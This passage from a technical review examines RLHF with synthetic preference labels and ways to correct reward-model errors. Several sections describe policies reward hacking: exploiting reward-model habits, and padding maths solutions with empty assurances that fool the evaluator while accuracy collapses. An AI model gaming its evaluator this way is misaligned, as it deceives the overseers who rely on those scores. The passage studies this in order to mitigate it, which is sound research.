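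*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) rescales its reward until the mean preference probability is 0.9. If it samples its labels with those probabilities, its overall error rate is about the same as that of a mistaken teacher that is wrong in 10 per cent of pairs, but the errors would be distributed differently. If half of the pairs were close and half were clear, sampled labels might contradict the reward in 19 per cent of the close pairs and 1 per cent of the clear ones, while the mistaken teacher would be wrong in 10 per cent of both. A Bradley-Terry learner assumes the first pattern and can average it out, so a test that uses only sampled labels gives it the easier kind of noise.

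Lee and colleagues changed one feature of the simulated teacher at a time, and they acknowledge that perhaps no single teacher behaves like a real person. All six teachers also base their labels on the task's own reward. The labels may contain errors or ignore part of that reward, but they never reflect a preference for anything the reward leaves out.

### Disagreement between people and scripted teachers

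In *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023), people and a perfect scripted teacher labelled pairs of robot clips, and their labels often differed on every task. In one maze example, the scripted teacher preferred a four-legged robot that was closer to the goal but had flipped over, while the human annotator preferred the other robot. Careless labelling is unlikely to explain the disagreements, because the human annotators were the researchers themselves, following written instructions.

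Kim and colleagues trained three kinds of reward model on each set of labels, then used each model to train policies. The simplest model bases the reward for each moment on that moment alone and adds up the rewards, as the scripted teacher does. The second also takes earlier moments into account. Preference Transformer, their own method, does this too and can weight some moments more than others. The table shows average scores, measured with each task's own reward or success rate.

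| Tasks | Labels | Simple sum | With history | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Scripted | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Maze | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Walking and hopping | Scripted | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Walking and hopping | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | Scripted | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| Robot arm | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

On walking and hopping, Preference Transformer's lead over the simple model grew from half a point with scripted labels to 21 points with human ones. The inverse crime would be expected to cause this distortion, since scripted labels favour the learner whose assumptions match the teacher's. The leading method also changed, from the second model with scripted labels to Preference Transformer with human ones. This is weaker evidence, because the second model's lead came from just one of the four tasks, and scores on that task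 varied widely between runs.

The scores somewhat favour scripted labels because those labels follow the same reward used to grade the policies. A policy trained on human labels might lose points for behaviour that people prefer. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Preference Transformer did about as well or better with human labels on the maze and walking tasks.

Scripted labels can also make a method look worse. An, Zuo and colleagues (2023) introduced DPPO in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*. Like DPO, DPPO learns from preferences without a reward model, but it is designed for control tasks. They compared it with Preference Transformer's reward model combined with either of two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, IQL and CQL. With human labels, the average scores on walking and running tasks were 78.8 for DPPO, 67.8 for the IQL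 version and 62.2 for the CQL version. With scripted labels, DPPO and the IQL version scored about the same as before, but the CQL version did much worse.

DPPO still had the highest average, but scripted labels exaggerated how badly one of its competitors performed. Since the IQL and CQL versions use the same kind of reward model, the effect of scripted labels must also depend on the algorithm that optimises the reward, so no fixed correction could turn scores obtained with scripted labels into estimates of scores with human ones.

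### AlpacaFarm's comparison with human feedback

The best evidence in favour of simulation comes from AlpacaFarm. Dubois and colleagues used prompted language models as annotators instead of a formula applied to a known reward. They created 13 annotators by varying the model, the prompt format and the examples in the prompt. They also flipped 25 per cent of the training labels at random. The same 13 annotators graded the results, without the flips.

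Dubois and colleagues then ran the main training methods twice, once with simulated labels and grades and once with human ones. The table shows how often each model's responses beat those of a fixed OpenAI model.

| Method | Simulated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 samples | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration, which imitates the best samples | 41.9% | 45.7% |
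| Supervised training on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Supervised training on 10,000 examples (the starting model) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Imitating the preferred response in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The rank correlation between simulated and human results was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. That figure includes models such as GPT-4 that the team did not train, so only the grading differed between their simulated and human results. For the six models in the table, the correlation is 0.94 because the two supervised models, which used no preference labels, swap places. The evidence about preference learning therefore comes from only four methods, which ranked in the same order both times. That would happen by chance one time in 24. Dubois and colleagues left two other methods out of the human evaluation because they had done poorly during development, so it is unknown whether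 people would also have ranked them low.

Simulation matched the results with people less well on the sizes of the improvements than on the order of the methods. PPO gained about 10 points over the starting model in simulation and 11 with people, but expert iteration gained 5.2 points in simulation and only 1.4 with people. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so noise may explain some of this difference. Suitable training settings also differed, including the best range for the KL penalty, which changed because the reward models had different scales.

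The random flips were important for reproducing the results obtained with human labels. Without flips, the pool of 13 annotators agreed with the majority of three people 65 per cent of the time, about as often as another person did. A single GPT-4 prompt could do at least as well, but its labels were far more consistent than human ones. They differed from their own majority verdict 10 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for people and 43 per cent for the pool with flips. Heavy optimisation eventually lowered the win rate with human labels and with the noisy pool, but not with the single GPT-4 prompt. With that prompt, best-of-1,024 sampling also appeared much better than PPO, contrary to the human result.

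Most of the difference came from the label flips, which fits the earlier account of how random label errors contribute to overoptimisation. A simulated annotator can therefore agree well with people and still be misleading in a study of how far a policy can safely be optimised.

A realistic simulator does not necessarily produce good training labels. When people judged the models, the PPO policy trained on the noisy simulated labels won 43 per cent of comparisons, slightly fewer than the starting model's 44 per cent. The policy trained on GPT-4's more consistent labels won 50 per cent, and the one trained on human labels won 55 per cent.

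### From simulated results to claims about people

An experiment with a known reward can show whether a method recovers that reward, how many labels it needs and how the optimiser behaves, but only for the kind of labels used. The number of labels needed is especially sensitive to the assumed noise. If each label favours the better response with probability 0.9, a majority vote of three labels is right 97 per cent of the time. In AlpacaFarm, a person agreed with the majority of three others 66 per cent of the time. If every pair were equally difficult, that probability would be about 0.74, and a majority vote would need 13 labels to be right as often. A claim that a method needs few comparisons is therefore more convincing if it holds at several noise levels.

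Simulation cannot show that a preference formula describes people, because with enough data the formula that generated the labels will always fit them at least as well as any other. In a separate test, Knox and colleagues used the formulas to predict held-out human choices. The summed-reward model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, compared with 0.69 for guessing 50 per cent every time. A more flexible formula, which sets the weight of each part of the regret calculation separately, reached 0.55. It gave the value of a clip's starting position only about half the weight that the regret model does. Neither of the two original models described people exactly, even though the team had taught participants the reward and excluded those who seemed to misunderstand the task, leaving 50 of 143.

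## Adding information the labelling model does not have

Outside such experiments, nobody knows the true reward, so a developer has to work with an r_φ whose mistakes are mostly unknown. The developer can train more cautiously on the existing evidence, or look for wrong labels and repair them. Neither adds evidence about what people prefer, so a mistake that runs through all the labels can survive both. Correcting it takes human judgements or answers that someone can check, though sometimes surprisingly few are enough.

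### Caution over several reward models

A developer can make a policy cautious by requiring it to do well under several reward models at once. Fisch and colleagues start from a set of plausible reward models r₁, …, r_k and look for the policy that maximises

min over i of [average r_i under π − average r_i under π_ref] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The minimum means that a policy gets credit only for the improvement that the least favourable reward model grants it.

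In the earlier three-response example, r_φ gives A, B and C scores of 0, 1 and 2, while their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0. Suppose a second reward model gives A and B the same scores as r_φ but may score C differently. The table shows the best cautious policy at β = 1.

| Second model's score for C | A | B | C | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.292 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.439 |
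| 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.496 |

In the last row, the models disagree so much about C that its probability under the policy stays at its starting value of 0.20. In the first row, both models score C too high by the same amount, so caution has no effect.

In practice, Fisch and colleagues minimise a distillation loss. For each small batch of pairs, they compute the loss against the reward model whose score gaps the policy already matches best, and add a penalty of γ × KL(π_ref ‖ π). They present this as equivalent to the objective above, but that is true only if the set of reward models includes every weighted average of its members.

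The team fitted five reward models to subsets of the summary data in which the longer summary won 20, 40, 50, 60 or 80 per cent of the time, so that the models would disagree. When the full training set favoured shorter summaries but the oracle did not, the ensemble generally beat every method that used a single reward model. The reward model that the policy matched best often had the opposite length bias from the training data. When longer summaries won more than 60 per cent of the training pairs, distilling a single reward model worked best. On a general helpfulness dataset with no added bias, the ensemble beat the starting policy 65.8 per cent of the time, against 65.6 per cent for a single distilled model and 64.2 per cent for DPO.

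An ensemble made from several checkpoints of one reward model brought no gain. The successful ensemble depended on the researchers knowing that length was the problem, information the labels alone did not supply.

### Why agreement can hide an error

Averaging several reward models can't remove the mistakes they share. Suppose each model's error has a variance of 1, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The average score of k models then has an error variance of

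ρ + (1 − ρ)/k.

Adding models shrinks only the second term. With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6, and no number of models can bring it below 0.5. If true quality also has a variance of 1, the response picked from 16 has a true quality of 1.25 with one model, 1.40 with five, and at most 1.44 with any number. Scoring without error would give 1.77.

The disagreement between models is also a poor guide to how wrong they are. In this example, their scores for a response typically differ with a standard deviation of 0.71, while each model's error has a standard deviation of 1. If the models share their entire error, they agree perfectly and the ensemble's estimated uncertainty is zero.

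Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured errors of this kind in four reward models of different sizes, all trained on the same public preference data. They compared the models' choices with the majority vote of three people on pairs that differed mainly in one feature. When the feature was vagueness or technical jargon, the models disagreed with people more than half the time on average. This means that more than two of the four models were wrong about a typical pair, so a vote among them would not have helped much.

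Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the caution into a single reward model instead. After ordinary training, they adjust the reward r to minimise

[average r of the best-of-n responses picked by r − average r of reference responses] + c × (loss on the preference data).

The first part lowers the scores of the responses the reward model currently rates highest. The second part, weighted by c, keeps the scores consistent with the recorded comparisons. A response can therefore keep an unusually high score only if the comparisons support it.

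On summaries, adjusting the reward raised the win rate of best-of-n responses against human-written ones from 32.0 to 39.2 per cent. Reinforcement learning against the adjusted reward also worked well without a KL penalty, even though the policy moved far from the data. Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-n sampling does about as well with the adjusted reward as with any other reward, if the dataset covers the responses that the other reward selects.

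As with the pessimistic variants of DPO, this guarantee is relative to the reward that generated the comparisons, so it does not protect against r_φ's errors when the labels come from r_φ.

### Correcting random label errors

Methods for noisy labels usually start from the assumption that errors are random. Robust DPO, introduced in 2024, supposes that each label has the same probability ε of being flipped. Let ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) be the ordinary DPO loss, where m is the gap in implied rewards in favour of the recorded winner. The robust loss is

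[(1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

The subtraction cancels the effect of the flips. Let m now be the gap in favour of the correct winner. With probability 1 − ε the label is correct and the loss is as written, and with probability ε the label is flipped and m changes sign. Averaging the two cases removes the ℓ(−m) terms and leaves

[(1 − ε)² − ε²] ℓ(m) / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ(m),

which is the loss on correct labels.

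If the recorded labels favour y₁ in a fraction q of cases, the robust loss is lowest at σ(m) = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), as long as this value lies between 0 and 1. The annotators in the earlier example press the wrong button 10 per cent of the time, so ε = 0.1. The formula then corrects the recorded 68 per cent to 73 per cent, which gives the correct gap of 1.

The same correction increases the error for responses B and C in the three-response example. The labelling reward makes C win 73 per cent of sampled labels, although the true reward would make it win only 27 per cent. The loss corrects for random flips that have not occurred, which raises C's win probability to 79 per cent. The learned gap in favour of C grows from 1 to 1.32, when the true gap is −1. Hard labels make this worse, because C wins every time and the robust loss then falls without limit as the gap grows. It therefore pushes the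 policy towards C harder than ordinary DPO does.

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, point out that robust losses typically apply one noise rate to every pair. Their method judges each pair separately, using the policy being trained:

1. Train with ordinary DPO for a warm-up period.
2. For each pair, calculate m and standardise it with a running mean and standard deviation.
3. Convert the result into weights for three possibilities: the label is correct, the label is flipped, or the pair is close to a tie. A large positive value favours the first, a large negative one the second, and a value near zero the third.
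4. Use the weights to mix the ordinary DPO loss, the DPO loss with the label reversed, and a loss that keeps m small.
5. Blend this mixture with ordinary DPO, giving it more influence when one of the three weights dominates.

Cho and colleagues flipped 30 per cent of the training labels at random and compared each method with ordinary DPO trained on the original labels. PLC-DPO beat that baseline on 61.9 per cent of 80 test prompts. The next-best method beat it on 56.9 per cent, and the other four on less than 40 per cent. With so few prompts, the 5-point lead over the next-best method could easily be noise, but the lead over the other four is too large for that.

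A reward model did most of the grading, and its scores overstated the method's advantage. On the same test prompts, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with PLC-DPO on the original labels beat ordinary DPO 77 per cent of the time when the reward model graded the responses, and 61 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. PLC-DPO won more than half the comparisons with either grader, so the improvement is probably real but smaller than the main results imply.

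Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may fail when the policy and the reference model share systematic errors. Synthetic labels make such errors likely. If r_φ consistently scores long answers higher, the policy learns that bias during the warm-up, and most of the biased labels then look correct. A few accurate labels that favour a short answer would look flipped, so the method might reverse them.

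### Corrections for a known bias

A developer who knows how a reward model's preferences differ from people's can correct the difference directly. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) takes this information from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from language models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, as in chess. A model rated D points above another should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), which is 64 per cent for a difference of 100.

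Zhu and colleagues found that reward models' average scores mostly rose with the Elo ratings of the models that wrote the responses, but that some small models scored far too high. These models had usually gone through preference training, often with labels from language models. The worst case was a version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. CHARM corrects for this as follows:

1. Have the overrated model and a reference model, GPT-4o mini, answer the same 20,000 prompts.
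2. Score the answers and calculate how often the reward model expects the overrated model to win, on average.
3. Find the constant that, when added to all of the overrated model's scores, makes this average match the Elo prediction.
4. Label the pairs with the adjusted scores and train the reward model on them.

As a control, Zhu and colleagues also retrained each reward model on 20,000 of its own unadjusted labels. Across five reward models, this raised average accuracy on RM-Bench by only 0.1 points, while labels adjusted using one number based on many human votes raised it by 0.7. The most overgenerous reward model gained most, going from 69.9 to 71.5 per cent overall and from 68.7 to 73.9 per cent on chat. The control result fits the data processing argument, because the models learned almost nothing new from their own labels.

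But CHARM lowers all of an overrated model's scores by the same constant, even if the reward model overrates only that model's long answers and scores its short ones correctly. Accuracy on RM-Bench's hardest pairs fell for three of the five reward models. The Elo ratings also come from prompts that Arena's users chose, which may differ from the 20,000 training prompts. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether the corrected reward models train better policies.

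Bharadwaj and colleagues aimed their correction at length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each of these features, they had a language model rewrite a response to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite that version back, so that both versions carried similar side effects of rewriting. On average across the five features, a stronger presence of the feature correlated at +0.36 with reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

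Some of these preferences had a visible source in the training data. When only one of two responses used list formatting, it was the recorded winner 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one used jargon, it won just 54.4 per cent of the time, yet the reward models developed a strong preference for jargon.

To counter these habits, the researchers added training pairs in which the original chosen response is labelled as better than a version of the rejected response with more of the unwanted feature. After this training, the models disagreed with the human majority in 32.5 per cent of test pairs, down from 39.4 per cent, though the results varied by feature.

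| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points |
| List formatting | +4.7 points |

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. The reward models already chose sycophantic responses less often than people did, and lists about as often, but the added pairs still taught them to avoid both. Human judgements had shown how far each of the models' preferences differed from people's, but nobody used those judgements to set the strength of each correction or to label the new pairs. Basing the number of added pairs on the measured difference might avoid overcorrection.

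### Penalties for biases found during training

These corrections require someone to know the bias in advance. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* looks for biases while the policy trains. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's responses with their scores, and describes any bad habit that the reward model seems to encourage. A smaller model then checks every response for the habits on the current list, and the training reward becomes

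r_φ(x,y) − 0.5 × (number of listed habits in the response).

The list drops a habit once the sampled responses no longer show it.

The researchers tested the method, called Dynalize, on creative writing and on replies to patients in clinical counselling. With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising, but the score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end of training. About 60 per cent of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". With the penalties added, the benchmark score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80.

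They also tried to repair the reward model by retraining it on 30,000 original pairs and about 15,000 corrective pairs built from the habits they had found. A new policy trained against the retrained model still learned to exploit it, mostly through different habits. The retrained model's accuracy on held-out comparisons was 78.6 per cent, against 78.5 for the original, so this standard test would not have shown how either model would behave under optimisation.

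Dynalize adds information from another language model's judgment of which habits are bad. If that model shares a bias with r_φ, it is unlikely to write a penalty for that bias. The method also reacts to a habit only after it has appeared in several responses.

A developer building a synthetic dataset could subtract the same penalties from r_φ before labelling. If two responses had equal scores and one showed a single listed habit, that response's soft label would fall from 0.50 to 0.38. On a fixed dataset, though, the penalties could cover only habits already present in the responses, so the developer would need new samples to catch habits that emerge later.

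### A small share of verified answers

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, show how much a small amount of reliable evidence can help. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics without giving it the correct answers. The same model served as the evaluator. It was given each solution along with the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes".

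At first, accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to over 90, almost matching a model rewarded using the true answers. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled up with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Adding three evaluators from other model families and averaging the four rewards made training smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. The policy found phrases that most of the evaluators accepted. Using different model families is a harder test of ensembles than using copies of a single model, although averaging is less conservative than taking the lowest reward.

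Rentschler and Roberts then included the true answer in the evaluator's prompt for a random share of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable when 10 per cent of prompts included the true answer, and declined only slightly when 1 per cent did, or about one prompt in each batch of 96.

The logarithm in the reward may help explain why so few true answers were enough. Suppose an empty assurance raises the evaluator's probability of "Yes" on a wrong solution from 0.98 to 0.999, which adds only 0.02 to the reward. If the evaluator can see the true answer and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.01, the reward is −4.6. Even if this happens on only 1 per cent of prompts, it lowers the average reward by about 0.05, more than the assurance adds. A reward that penalised exposed errors less severely might require more true answers.

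The policy also could not tell which problems had a true answer attached, because only the evaluator received it. Checking only the mathematics prompts in a general chat dataset would be weaker protection, since the policy could learn to solve mathematics and still produce responses that the evaluator overrates on other prompts. Human judgements of open-ended responses are also noisier than exact answers, so 1 per cent may not be enough for them.

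### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

Mixing fresh human labels into the synthetic dataset is inefficient when r_φ has a consistent bias. In the earlier comparison of C with B, taking a tenth of the labels from people would lower C's share of wins only from 73 to 68 per cent. The mixture would favour C until half of the labels were human.

The human labels are more useful for measuring how wrong the model is. *Prediction-powered inference*, introduced in 2023, does this for averages such as win rates. Let f be the model's label for a comparison and h the human label, each 1 if the new policy wins and 0 otherwise. With model labels on N comparisons and human labels on a random subset of n, the basic estimate is

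(mean of f over all N) + (mean of h − f over the n).

The first part is precise but may be biased, and the second part estimates the bias. If the subset is random, the sum equals the human win rate on average, however poor the model is.

Suppose a reward model labels 10,000 comparisons, and the new policy wins 70 per cent of them. People judge a random 400 of the same comparisons. On those 400, the new policy wins 71 per cent by the model's labels and 60 per cent by the human labels. The difference is −11 points, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 11 = 59 per cent.

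The precision of this depends on how often the model and people disagree on individual comparisons. If only the model favours the new policy in 18 per cent of the 400 comparisons and only people favour it in 7 per cent, they disagree in 25 per cent, which is typical of the reward models described earlier.

| Estimate | Win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 model labels alone | 70.0% | 0.5 points |
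| 400 human labels alone | 60.0% | 2.4 points |
| Model labels plus the full correction | 59.0% | 2.4 points |
| Same, with model labels at half weight | 59.5% | 2.2 points |

The model's own estimate has the smallest standard error but is wrong by about 10 points. The basic correction removes the bias but is no more precise than the human labels alone, because at this rate of disagreement the model adds as much noise as information.

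The last row reduces the model's influence by using

(mean of h over the n) + w × [(mean of f over all N) − (mean of f over the n)],

with w = 0.5. Setting w to 1 gives the basic estimate, and setting it to 0 ignores the model. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a 2024 extension, PPI++, that tunes the contribution of the predictions in this way. In the example, the best weight is about one half, and the result is as precise as about 500 human labels alone. With a better model that disagreed with people only 15 per cent of the time, but had the same 11-point bias, the basic estimate would be as precise as about 675 human labels.

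A developer can collect more human labels where the model is unsure, and correct for the unequal sampling by dividing each difference h − f by the probability of selecting that comparison. This is a simple case of a doubly robust estimator. Choosing comparisons by hand, without known probabilities, would lose the guarantee. Most work on AI evaluation assumes a sampling plan fixed in advance, while *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking* deals with rankings in which earlier votes determine which models people compare next.

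The same correction can in principle apply to training, because the DPO loss is linear in the label. On the pairs that people checked, one can replace the synthetic label q with q + (h − q)/p, where h is the human label and p is the probability of checking a pair. The other labels stay unchanged. The average label then equals the human win rate. In the example with B and C, checking a tenth of the pairs would bring the average label for C from 0.73 down to the correct 0.27, while mixing in the same human labels only brought it to 0.68.

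The correction adds noise to the labels. An individual corrected label would be 3.42 when a person prefers C and −6.58 when a person prefers B. A flexible policy can lower the loss on such a pair without limit, much as it can under robust DPO with hard labels. The correction is therefore safer for estimating a few quantities, such as how much r_φ overrates long answers, than for training a large policy directly.

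None of these estimates removes a bias that the human raters share. They also apply only to the responses people checked and others sampled in the same way. After another round of training, the policy produces different responses, so a developer needs a new human sample to estimate r_φ's error on them.

### What to disclose

A reader can judge how far such problems affect a result only if the paper reports where its labels and grades came from.

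| Question | What to report |
|---|---|
| Who labelled the pairs? | The exact model or people; whether labels were hard, sampled or soft; the label temperature; any filtering |
| What did training optimise? | The loss and β; the reference policy in each round; how the developers sampled and selected responses |
| Who graded the policy? | Every grader, including the one that chose the checkpoint and training settings |
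| What did they share? | The human comparisons behind each reward model; shared base models; any training on another model's outputs |

The last row is the hardest to fill in, because public reward models are often trained on several datasets, some of which contain labels from other models. If the developers don't know a dataset's origin, they should say so instead of describing the grader as independent.

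Publishing the policy's responses with their scores from r_φ also helps. Other researchers can then have people judge a random sample and calculate the correction themselves, without repeating the training.
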